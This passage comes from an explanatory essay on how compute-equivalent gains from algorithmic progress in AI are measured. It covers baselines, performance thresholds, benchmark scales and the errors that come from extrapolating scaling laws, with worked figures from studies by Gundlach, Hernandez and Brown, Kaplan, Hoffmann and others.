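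If the modern components need each other, as in the car analogy, adding them one at a time to the retro Transformer should give gains whose product is smaller than the joint gain. Sanderson and colleagues ran this kind of test on other components, adding layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention to nanoGPT separately and together. For the compact model, the separate gains multiply to 3.65 and the joint gain was 3.48. For the full model, the figures are 1.92 and 1.80. The products are slightly larger than the joint gains, by about as much as noise could explain. Those three changes therefore seem nearly independent, but the four that Gundlach and colleagues reverted could still interact.

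In a larger experiment, reported in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained combinations of model recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gain was 3.7× from the newer model recipe and 12.0× from the newer data, which multiply to about 44×. But measured jointly, the gain was 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15× over six years.

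Reading both gains at the same budget could explain part of this. Patel and Han start from the older run and find how much compute the newer method needs to match it. Once better data has reduced the budget from 10¹⁹ FLOP to about 8 × 10¹⁷, the gain from the model recipe should be read at that smaller budget, where it could well be smaller.

Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variance in benchmark scores at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. But additive scores imply multiplicative gains only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for every combination. They also trained each combination in that grid only once, so noise may hide some interactions.

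Published lower bounds make it even harder to tell how improvements combine. Minerva's gain in mathematics was above 67 from cleaner data, and Davidson and colleagues put it above 2,000 with majority voting added. The gain from voting could still be less than 30, the result of dividing 2,000 by 67, because the gain from cleaner data could be far above 67. Davidson and colleagues leave open how much such techniques could achieve in combination.

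### How the baseline sets the rate of progress

The baseline also determines how fast the gain grows over time. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. Their compute follows the trend for notable models, which is less steep than the trend for the top model at each date. The gain grows by about 63% a year when these models are measured against LSTMs, but it does not grow when they are measured against dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

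The difference comes from the slopes of the curves. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM is proportional to about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's budget. Compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, so the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 1.73, each year. The published rate is 63% a year rather than 73%. This may be because the 63% figure also appears in an earlier version of the study, which used different fits. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models have a constant gain of 2 over dense ones, so the growth rate of that gain is zero.

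Using a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule for dividing compute as the baseline gives another rate. The gain from correcting the rule is 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and 5.8 at 4.1 times that budget, a rise of almost 60% in a year. The newer recipe stays the same during the year in all of these comparisons.

The zero growth rate against dense Transformers is less certain than the growth against LSTMs, because it follows from assuming that the gain over dense Transformers is constant. Forethought cites two papers on the gain of mixture-of-experts models. One puts it at 7 with 10²² FLOP and the other at 20 with 10²⁰ FLOP, but in both it grows with compute. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an online summary of the study, argues that many comparisons understate the gain because they don't use the best amount of data for each architecture. If the gain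 over dense Transformers grew as C^0.1, the rate would be about 15% a year.

Measuring against an old baseline can therefore make one invention look like steady progress from many. Forethought illustrates this with figures from an earlier version of the study. With the historical growth in compute, the gain over the LSTM rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and the switch to the Transformer accounts for nearly all of that. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses the Transformer as its baseline and estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have added "another maybe 10×" since 2018.

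### Last year's best recipe as the baseline

Using a moving baseline means comparing each year's best recipe with the previous year's best. The resulting gain measures what that year's research added at the scale where people now train. Gains measured against a fixed baseline, such as the LSTM, also include the growing benefit of older inventions as compute increases.

Suppose compute rises 4.1-fold in a year and researchers find an improvement that gives a gain of 1.2 over last year's recipe, the moving baseline. The larger budget alone raises the gain over the LSTM by a factor of 1.73. The improvement raises it by a further factor of 1.2^1.39, or 1.29, because an LSTM needs more than 1.2 times the compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.2 times as much. Together they raise it 2.2-fold. If researchers find nothing the next year but compute grows at the same rate, the gain over the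 moving baseline is 1.0, while the gain over the LSTM still rises by 73%.

Yearly gains, each measured against the previous year's recipe, multiply to the total gain over the oldest recipe if they are all measured at the same performance level. If each is measured at that year's frontier performance instead, the product is not the gain over any particular recipe. It can summarize how much researchers discovered, but we can't use it to work out how much compute an LSTM would need to match a current model.

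A moving baseline has a practical advantage, because last year's recipe has usually been trained at close to the current scale. But the yearly gains can be small compared with the measurement error. Multiplying ten gains with independent errors of 5% each would give a product with an error of about 16%. If each recipe's compute is measured once and reused in both of its comparisons, the intermediate errors cancel, leaving only those in the first and last measurements.

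The order of discovery also affects how much credit each improvement gets. In the first example in the table above, whichever component researchers find first gets a gain of 1.33 and the other gets 3. Similarly, in the speedrun record that djdumpling reports, a change to the attention mechanism made it possible to shorten training by 30 steps, and the two changes together took 0.6 seconds off the record. A list of records or a series of yearly gains can't show how to divide that saving between them. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* attributes the gains in its own contest using a separate set of matched runs with several random seeds.

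Even a moving baseline can't show what researchers would have found if compute had stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that, because researchers expected to have more compute, they may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale. With a fixed compute budget, they might have looked for different improvements.

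## At what level of performance should the two methods be compared?

Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain at AlexNet's accuracy, but the gain would have been about 30-fold at an accuracy 0.3 percentage points lower. A small change in the accuracy threshold can matter this much because the last small improvements in a training run often take a large share of its compute.

### The AlexNet experiment

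AlexNet classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Hernandez and Brown measured its top-5 accuracy, the share of test images for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses. They trained an open-source re-implementation for 90 epochs, or passes through the 1.28 million training images, and used the 79.1% accuracy it reached as the threshold.

They then trained newer classifiers with minimal tuning and counted the epochs each needed to match AlexNet. EfficientNet's developers supplied the figures for that model.

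For each image, AlexNet's forward pass, which produces the guesses, takes 0.77 billion operations. Training on the image takes about three times as many, as it does for a Transformer. The total for AlexNet is therefore

0.77 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

EfficientNet-b0 needs 0.39 billion operations for a forward pass and matched AlexNet after four epochs, which comes to 6.0 × 10¹⁵. The ratio is 44. (The published table labels these totals as teraflop/s-days, which would make them 86 times larger. This appears to be a labelling error, and it doesn't affect the ratio.)

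| Classifier | Year | Forward pass (billion operations) | Epochs to match AlexNet | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.77 | 90 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 7.98 | 12 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 2.00 | 8 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 3.86 | 8 | 2.2 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 0.57 | 11 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 0.14 | 20 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 0.39 | 4 | 44 |

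VGG-11's gain over AlexNet depends heavily on the threshold. VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach 79.1%, so its gain at that threshold is below one. At a threshold of 85%, its gain would be infinite, because VGG-11 reached 86.8% but AlexNet, at its published size, could not reach 85% with any amount of compute.

### Moving the threshold a little

A threshold set at the end of the baseline's run depends on how long its developers happened to train it. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the remaining 28 took almost a third of the compute to add 0.3 points. If the original developers had stopped at epoch 62, the gain would have been 44 × 62/90, or about 30. Hernandez and Brown mention this dependence as a limitation and see no simple way around it.

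The newer models, by contrast, pass 79.1% early in their runs, so the result depends on how quickly they learn at the start. Smoothing their learning-rate schedules therefore often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold. EfficientNet's learning rate normally builds up over five epochs, longer than the four it took to match AlexNet, so one of its developers reran it with a one-epoch build-up.

Hernandez and Brown also tried a higher threshold, ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%. A larger EfficientNet reached it in 71 epochs, using a tenth of the compute ResNet-50 had needed four years earlier. At this threshold, efficiency doubled about every 17 months, compared with about every 16 months for the 44-fold gain over seven years at the lower threshold. Hernandez and Brown had worried that the pace would depend heavily on the threshold and were surprised by how similar the results were.

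This is only weak reassurance, because the baseline changed along with the threshold. ResNet-50, a newer and better method than AlexNet, set the higher threshold. The baseline also changes in their figures for English-to-French translation, where a Transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute and a better 2016 system with 9 times less. The gain is smaller at the harder threshold because the 2016 system was more efficient. Neither comparison tests how the gain changes when the threshold rises and the old method stays the same.

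### Easy thresholds and hard ones

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) argue in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that a single performance threshold is a poor basis for measuring progress. Better algorithms seem to matter little when the threshold is easy, because the old method can reach it with modestly more compute, but they seem to explain all the progress when the threshold is hard, because the old method may need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it.

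They fitted a formula to the results of published ImageNet models. It predicts top-1 accuracy, for which only the model's best guess counts:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C rises with the logarithm of training compute, D rises with the logarithm of the number of training images, and both rise with the year as methods improve. Since σ is below one, more compute cannot raise accuracy above σ(D). Under the published coefficients, this limit is about 86% for 2012 methods trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Such a method could not reach 88% with any amount of compute, and reaching 84% would take several hundred million times as much compute as reaching 60%.

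The next table shows how long better methods take, according to the formula, to halve the compute needed to reach each threshold. The last column converts this halving time to a gain over seven years, for comparison with the gain of 44.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) | Gain over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 1,900 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 2,500 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 5,900 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 53,000 |
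| 88% | 0.67 | 5 × 10³⁷ |

The last row shouldn't be treated as a measurement, because it comes from using the formula near its ceiling, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the formula may not extrapolate well. Even without that row, moving the threshold from 60% to 84% multiplies the gain by almost 30.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because AlexNet's accuracy is low. Their table gives little support for this. Near AlexNet's top-1 accuracy of about 63%, the formula still gives a halving time of under eight months, compared with the 16 that Hernandez and Brown measured. Most of the disagreement must come from something else, such as the choice of models or the uncertainty in the fit. The 95% interval on Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate, from 3.6 to 25 months, includes 16. They also point out that re-implementations can benefit from faster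 software libraries, but it isn't clear why that would change a gain counted in operations.

Hernandez and Brown had already accepted the main point. They think their 44-fold figure may greatly understate progress, because it only counts gains made after AlexNet. Nobody could classify images that well before 2012, and matching AlexNet by scaling up older methods would have taken far more compute. As an example, they say that scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used. If the comparison goes back further, to brute-force search, the gain becomes astronomical.

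A low threshold can also hide the strengths of newer methods. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a small vision Transformer did badly when given the same compute as a 1989 network for reading digits. The Transformer's advantage appears only with more compute, and its gain over the LSTM likewise grows as the loss falls.

The useful thresholds are those that both methods reach or nearly reach in practice, and using several is better than using one. When the ratio at a hard threshold is extremely large, Hernandez and Brown recommend looking at the whole graph of performance against compute instead. Unlike the ratio, the graph shows whether the old method just needs much more compute or has stopped improving.

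### Loss depends on the text and the tokenizer

Language-model loss is a convenient threshold because it falls smoothly with compute and has no ceiling at 100%. But a loss of 3.3 is only meaningful if the reader knows which text it was measured on. Code and repetitive legal notices are easier to predict than fiction, so the same model has a different loss on each. Josephson reports gains at equal loss on OpenWebText, while Gundlach and colleagues used C4.

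The gain can also vary with the test text. Davidson and colleagues reviewed a technique in which a model looks up similar passages in a database while it predicts the next words. On C4, a 425-million-parameter model using this technique beat an ordinary model with 7.5 billion parameters, so the gain was above 17. On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, even the 172-million-parameter version beat the 7.5-billion-parameter model, a gain above 43. On a set of news summaries, the technique barely helped. The gains may differ because the database held passages close to some of the test texts but not others.

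Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If a tokenizer produces longer tokens, the model makes fewer but harder predictions, and the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good.

Bits per byte removes this effect by dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

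The numerator is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole text, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.70 per token with tokens that average four bytes, and another has a loss of 3.20 with tokens that average five. The second model is better despite its higher loss per token, because it scores 0.92 bits per byte and the first scores 0.97. A comparison at equal loss per token would therefore have favored the wrong recipe.

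Bits per byte still depends on which text the models are tested on, and this causes the most trouble when the improvement is a better dataset. Each model usually predicts text like its own training data best, so the choice of test text can favour either dataset. If each model is tested on text held out from its own dataset, the one trained on more predictable text can score better without being more capable. Researchers who study data therefore often use benchmarks instead.

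### When the threshold is a benchmark score

A benchmark score is closer to what people want from a model, but it measures differences well only in the middle of its range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that scores follow the same S-shaped function as above:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the questions are similar in difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Within three families of Llama models, C rose by an average of 0.168 for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.

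With that slope and α = 1, going from 50% to 51% takes 1.27 times the compute, going from 90% to 91% takes twice the compute, and going from 98% to 99% takes about 66 times. A one-point error in the score, which could come from a handful of questions, is therefore harmless near 50% but makes the measured gain useless near 98%. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the curve, which is equally flat.

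Real benchmarks are less regular than this. Errors in the answer key can keep the best possible score below 100%, and guessing scores 25% on four-option questions. Scores can also stay level over a range of model sizes or get worse with scale, as they did on the algebra problems in the chain-of-thought example.

The gain can be enormous where the baseline scaling curve is nearly flat. If a technique raises a score by 10 points, and ten times the compute would also have raised it by 10 points, the gain is 10. If each tenfold increase in compute would have added only one point, the gain is 10¹⁰, even though the technique helps equally in both cases. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high gain may show only that extra training compute does little for that test.

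Their largest published bound, a gain above 3,900, comes from InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 human examples of following instructions, then trained it further with rewards from a second model that had learned to predict which answers people prefer. All of this took about 0.3% of GPT-3's original training compute.

Human raters compared the answers. The fine-tuning improved the answers' ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and the training with rewards improved them more than a 130-fold increase did. Multiplying the two factors gives 3,900, which implies that an ordinary GPT-3 would need about 5 trillion parameters to match the smallest model, which has 1.3 billion. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion, so nobody has observed one close to that size. The two factors also come from different comparisons, and such gains don't necessarily multiply.

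The rating was also almost exactly what the last stage of training was meant to improve, and Davidson and colleagues call the result overly optimistic. On many standard language tests, InstructGPT did little or no better than GPT-3. On three others, the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3, which implies a gain above 130. The gain therefore ranges from about one to thousands, depending on the test.

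One of those three tests is TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. A larger model may learn the misconceptions better, so extra compute may not raise its score much. That would help to explain why a technique for searching the web also had a gain above 220 on this test. The size of that gain depends as much on how TruthfulQA scores change with compute as on how much web search improves them.

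Selective reporting makes the problem worse. A technique's developers are more likely to report the tests on which it does well, and to compare it with a larger model when the comparison favors it. A survey of published results will therefore include too many flat baselines.

### A data gain on one test

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending for a short passage, often about an everyday activity. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in an online discussion of algorithmic progress, cites it as an example of a compute multiplier above 10 without distillation or synthetic data. The comparison involves three model families, including Gopher and Cerebras-GPT, each trained with a fixed recipe at several sizes.

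Model families that each follow a fixed recipe are a good basis for measuring a gain, since each family has its own curve of score against compute. But the families differ in how they divide compute between parameters and text, as well as in their data. Cerebras-GPT followed Hoffmann's rule for this split, while the largest Gopher was far from the best one. Some of the gain could therefore come from a better split rather than better text.

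Even if better data accounted for all of it, the multiplier would apply only to HellaSwag. FineWeb-Edu, for example, contains web pages that a classifier rated as educational, so it has more explanations and fewer advertisements and chat threads than ordinary web data. A model trained on it could do much better on science questions, somewhat better or no better on HellaSwag, and worse at predicting a random web page. The dataset would then have three different gains, the last of them below one.

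### Putting many tests on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks to avoid depending on any one. The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with most models tested on only some of them. They fitted the S-shaped function to all the scores at once to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Two models with no benchmark in common can then be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. Because the benchmarks range from easy to very hard, the scale extends past the point where any single one would reach its ceiling.

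The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, is set to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

With the average Llama slope of 0.168, the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(1.05/0.168), or about 520. This includes any improvement that came from using more compute. Dividing it by the ratio of GPT-5's compute to GPT-4's would leave the gain from better methods. Applied to the leading models over time, this calculation gives a gain of a factor of about 6 per year, with a range from 1 to 50, mainly because the slope is uncertain.

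The researchers also checked this result without using the slope. They used capability bands 0.3 units wide and looked for later models that reached the same band with less compute. The yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, depending on the band.

That range is mostly noise rather than evidence about thresholds. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300 and the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10, though they share two thirds of their width. Each band contains only 6 to 12 models. Given the 0.168 slope, models in the same band can also differ by a factor of 6 in compute, so they have "the same capability" only loosely. As another example of what can go wrong, the researchers note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a 5¹²-fold improvement per year.

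MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses many thresholds in a similar way. It takes capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, and training compute from Epoch AI's estimates. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and fits a line to show how fast the required compute fell. The 60× per year in the title is an average over these lines, with weights that the analysis describes as subjective. Averaging reduces the influence of any one level, but someone who cares about a particular level still needs its line.

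A single scale also hides differences between kinds of ability. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicts, and worse on one that requires recognizing places from images. If a new method improved only coding, its gain on the general scale would depend on how many of the 38 benchmarks involve coding. Splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight.

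### What reasoning models are worth

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg ask how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, an ordinary model, would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The threshold is therefore o1's score on each test. They use the relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed around 10 times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

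A summary on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the Transformer, "at least on some benchmarks". That qualification matters because step-by-step reasoning helps most with the kind of problems on those benchmarks. The gain also excludes the extra compute that a reasoning model uses each time it answers.

The general scale allows a rough comparison between GPT-4o, which has a capability of 1.77, and o1 at its high setting, which has 2.28. With the average Llama slope, the difference corresponds to about 21 times the compute, ranging from 13 times with the steepest of the three slopes to 70 times with the flattest. If both models had about the same pretraining compute, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed, these would be estimates of the gain from reasoning. They are somewhat higher than Ho and Berg's figure but compatible with it, given the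 uncertainty in the slope. However, the two estimates aren't independent, because the 38 benchmarks include GPQA and similar mathematics problems. The researchers acknowledge that the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

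## What happens when the baseline curve is extended beyond the runs that were trained?

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM would need 3,360 times as much compute to match a language model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is slightly more than Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Nobody will spend that much on an architecture the field gave up years ago, and the largest LSTM in the study used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The curve between those two compute levels is extrapolated over more than eight orders of magnitude, so an error of a few percent in its slope can change the gain severalfold.

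In 2020, Hernandez and Brown proposed extrapolating scaling laws to estimate how much larger older models would have to be to match current performance when a direct test costs too much. Their own measurements covered only cases where they could train both models. They cited the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues had just published, part of which later failed at larger scale.

### How an error in the exponent grows

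Let C_ref be a budget at which researchers have measured the older recipe's reducible loss, R_ref. Beyond it, they rely on the fitted curve

R(C) = R_ref · (C/C_ref)^(−a)

Setting R(C) equal to the loss to be matched, R*, gives

k = log₁₀(C_old/C_ref) = log₁₀(R_ref/R*) / a

where k is the number of orders of magnitude extrapolated. If the fitted exponent is a(1 + e) instead of a, the estimate of k becomes k/(1 + e), or about k − ek. The estimated compute, and the gain with it, is then too small by a factor of about 10^(ek). A 5% error in the exponent changes the gain by a factor of 10^0.15, or 1.4, over three orders of magnitude and by a factor of 2 over six.

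The extrapolation distance k grows with the gain G because the older recipe's curve has to extend to G times the newer run's budget. The largest gains therefore also have the largest errors.

| Gain over the LSTM | Newer run (FLOP) | LSTM compute needed (FLOP) | Orders beyond the largest LSTM run | Effect of a 5% error in the LSTM's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 10¹⁷ | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 | 1.2× |
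| 77 | about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 | 1.5× |
| 3,360 | 1.3 × 10²² | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 8.6 | 2.7× |

The newer curve may need extending too. Gundlach and colleagues trained no Transformer near 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so they also extrapolate the loss that the LSTM has to match. A 5% error in the Transformer's exponent over those five orders of magnitude changes the gain by a factor of about 2.3. If both exponents are too high by the same percentage, most of the error cancels because the gain depends mainly on their ratio, so a 5% error in both changes the gain by a factor of only about 1.2.

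### The extrapolations to 2017 and 2023

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing LSTMs with Transformers gave a gain of 77 at 2017 compute budgets. Counting back from 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023 at their growth rate of 4.1-fold a year gives a 2017 budget of about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Other estimates of this gain are 60 and, at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, 20 to 50. These make 77 plausible, but they give little support to the 2023 total, which lies another five orders of magnitude along the LSTM's curve.

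To test the total, they changed the gap between the two exponents, about 0.026, by 25% in each direction. They did this in two ways:

| What stays fixed when the exponent changes | Total with a smaller gap | Published total | Total with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 485 | 3,360 | 35,860 |
| The coefficient of the power law | 17 | 3,360 | 2.16 million |

The formula for k accounts for the difference. A quarter of the gap is 0.0065, or about 10% of the LSTM's exponent of 0.067. The range from 10¹⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP spans 9.6 orders of magnitude. Changing the exponent by 0.0065 in either direction over that range gives totals of about 470 and 36,500, close to the published pair.

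The coefficient of a power law is the reducible loss at C = 1, a training run of a single operation. Changing the exponent while holding the coefficient fixed rotates the curve around that point, which is 25.6 orders of magnitude from the target. With the coefficient fixed, the same calculation gives about 18 and 1.9 million.

Changing the exponent while holding the coefficient fixed pivots the curve around a run of one operation, which is meaningless, and the resulting curves miss the data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the fitted LSTM loss is about 5.3. The altered exponents would make it 4.5 or 6.2, and the training runs rule out both. The range from 485 to 35,860 is therefore the better guide to the uncertainty. The best pivot is near the middle of the fitted runs, where errors in the fitted line's slope and height are roughly independent.

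The choice of 25% is a matter of judgement. The fitting error on each exponent is at most 0.001, which would change the total by a factor of only about 1.4. But exponents differ between studies of the same architecture, from about 0.09 to 0.15 for Transformers trained with different tokenizers and data. A 10% error in the exponent of an LSTM, which few people have tried to scale, would not be surprising.

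Rounding the printed coefficients shifts the gain by about a fifth at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and by more when the curves are extended this far. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the rounded fits give the modern Transformer a gain of about 3,600 over the LSTM, before counting mixture-of-experts models, while the published factors imply only about 1,700. An LSTM exponent of 0.0665 would give 5,600 and one of 0.0675 would give 2,300, although both round to about 0.067. A paper that reports an extrapolated gain should print more digits, or replace the coefficient with the loss at a budget inside the fitted range.

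### What the revision changed

The first version of the study, from November 2025, used LSTMs with up to 11.2 million parameters, and the revision goes up to 20.5 million. Comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of how stable the numbers are.

| Where the gain is read | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss of 5.3 | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| Total loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| 2017 budget | 91 | 77 |
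| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's rule | 725 | 352 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, all improvements | 6,930 | 3,360 |

Near the training runs, the gains rose slightly, though part of that may be due to a change of method, since fitted curves and individual runs give different gains. The gain at the 2017 budget fell by 15%, and the gain at the 2023 budget halved. A small change in slope is enough to cause this. Over nine orders of magnitude, raising the LSTM's exponent by about 0.002 halves the gain.

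Articles can keep quoting an extrapolated gain after it has been revised. In August 2026, Forethought quoted the first version's figure of 91, which it correctly described as extrapolated, and its total of 21,400 for 2025. The revised exponents would reduce that total to roughly 8,500. The doubling time that Forethought derives from the total, about 7 months, would hardly change because it depends on the total's logarithm. An extrapolation can therefore give a usable growth rate over eight years even when it is too uncertain to give a reliable multiple.

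### The floor under the curve

The irreducible loss matters little near the training runs, where it is less than half of the total loss, but it matters more as the target loss approaches it. Published estimates for web text range from 1.68 to 2.01. Some of this variation comes from real differences between texts and tokenizers, and some comes from the fitting.

Hoffmann's runs provide a good example, because researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same data to correct what they considered errors in the original procedure. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, list both sets of constants. The original irreducible loss is 1.693 and the refitted one is 1.817. The exponent of the compute-optimal curve also changes, from 0.155 to 0.178. The two sets of constants give these compute budgets for reaching a given loss:

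| Loss to match | Original fit (FLOP) | Refit (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 9.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.1 |
| 2.0 | 7.7 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²³ | 3 |
| 1.9 | 9.9 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| 1.8 | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | unreachable | undefined |

If this recipe were the baseline and a newer model reached a loss of 1.8, the original fit would give a finite gain, but the refit would leave the gain undefined because 1.8 is below its loss floor. Reporting the gain as infinite would suggest that the floor is known, when two analyses of the same runs give different estimates of it.

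Leaving out the floor, the loss that remains however much compute is used, causes the opposite error. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss as a power of compute with no floor, so their curve falls towards zero. Suppose the original Hoffmann fit is correct, and someone fits a plain power law that matches its height and slope at a loss of 3.0. The power law implies that going from 3.0 to 2.0 takes about 410 times as much compute, when it actually takes about 11,600 times as much. It also predicts that a finite amount of compute can reach a loss of 1.6, which is below the floor. The power law therefore makes the older recipe look better at large scale than it is, which leads to an underestimate of the compute-equivalent gain.

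Gundlach and colleagues use the same floor, 1.9, for the LSTM and the Transformer, which removes much of this uncertainty from the gain. If the true floor were 1.7 for both, and the curves kept their heights and slopes at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain of 3,600 from the rounded fits would drop to 2,700. If the floor were 2.0, the gain would rise to 4,200.

Extending the LSTM curve is risky because the LSTM may have a higher loss floor than the Transformer. The randomness in the text is the same for every model, but an architecture may also have limits that no amount of compute removes. With a Transformer floor of 1.9, the gain would be about 8,800 if the LSTM floor were 2.0, 700,000 if it were 2.3, and around 10¹³ if it were 2.6. If the LSTM floor were above 2.66, the loss the Transformer is predicted to reach, the gain would be undefined.

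The training runs barely distinguish these cases. Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, the LSTM curves with floors of 1.9 and 2.6 differ by about 0.003 in loss, less than the expected difference between two random seeds. Gundlach and colleagues also found a floor close to 1.9 when they fitted the LSTM alone. That is some evidence for a shared floor, but the range is too short for it to be strong.

### When the old recipe runs out of text

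Extending a scaling curve also assumes enough new text for every larger run. At Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, an LSTM trained with 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have about 600 billion parameters and need 12 trillion tokens. Developers have collected that much, but older datasets are far smaller. RefinedWeb, a public collection of web text, has roughly 600 billion tokens, and OpenWebText2 has about 30 billion.

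The rounded exponents imply that the LSTM would need over 10³⁰ FLOP and nearly 3,000 trillion tokens to match a Transformer trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. That is far more text than any developer has reported using, so nobody could train this baseline even with unlimited chips.

A fixed dataset also puts a floor under the loss. In Hoffmann's formula, a model trained on D tokens cannot have a loss below 1.69 + 410.7/D^0.28, however large it is. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla. If Chinchilla's recipe were restricted to RefinedWeb's 600 billion tokens, it could still match that loss by using a much larger model and nearly four times the compute. With fewer than about 320 billion tokens, no model size would be large enough to match it.

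Repeating the text would ease this limit, but a model learns less from a second pass than from new text, and a curve fitted to runs without repetition doesn't account for this. Training the old recipe on newer and larger datasets instead would make it a modernized baseline. Whoever reports the gain should state which approach they assumed.

### How Kaplan's fit went wrong

Kaplan and colleagues reported trends that in some cases spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, and their advice on model size influenced GPT-3 and several later models. They concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50. At Chinchilla's budget, Kaplan's rule gives about 800 billion parameters, more than ten times Chinchilla's actual size.

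Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the mistake and then removed its causes one at a time. They analysed over 900 training runs on two datasets, with 16 model sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters. They started from Kaplan's uncorrected exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size.

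| Change, each added to the ones above | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method reproduced | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the operations in the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune optimizer settings for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the network's internal result into a probability for every possible token. Leaving this layer out of the count misses about 10% of the operations in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model size. Many small models therefore reached their compute budgets before it ended, and needed extra text to get past it. The fixed batch of about half a million tokens left small models with only a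 few hundred updates.

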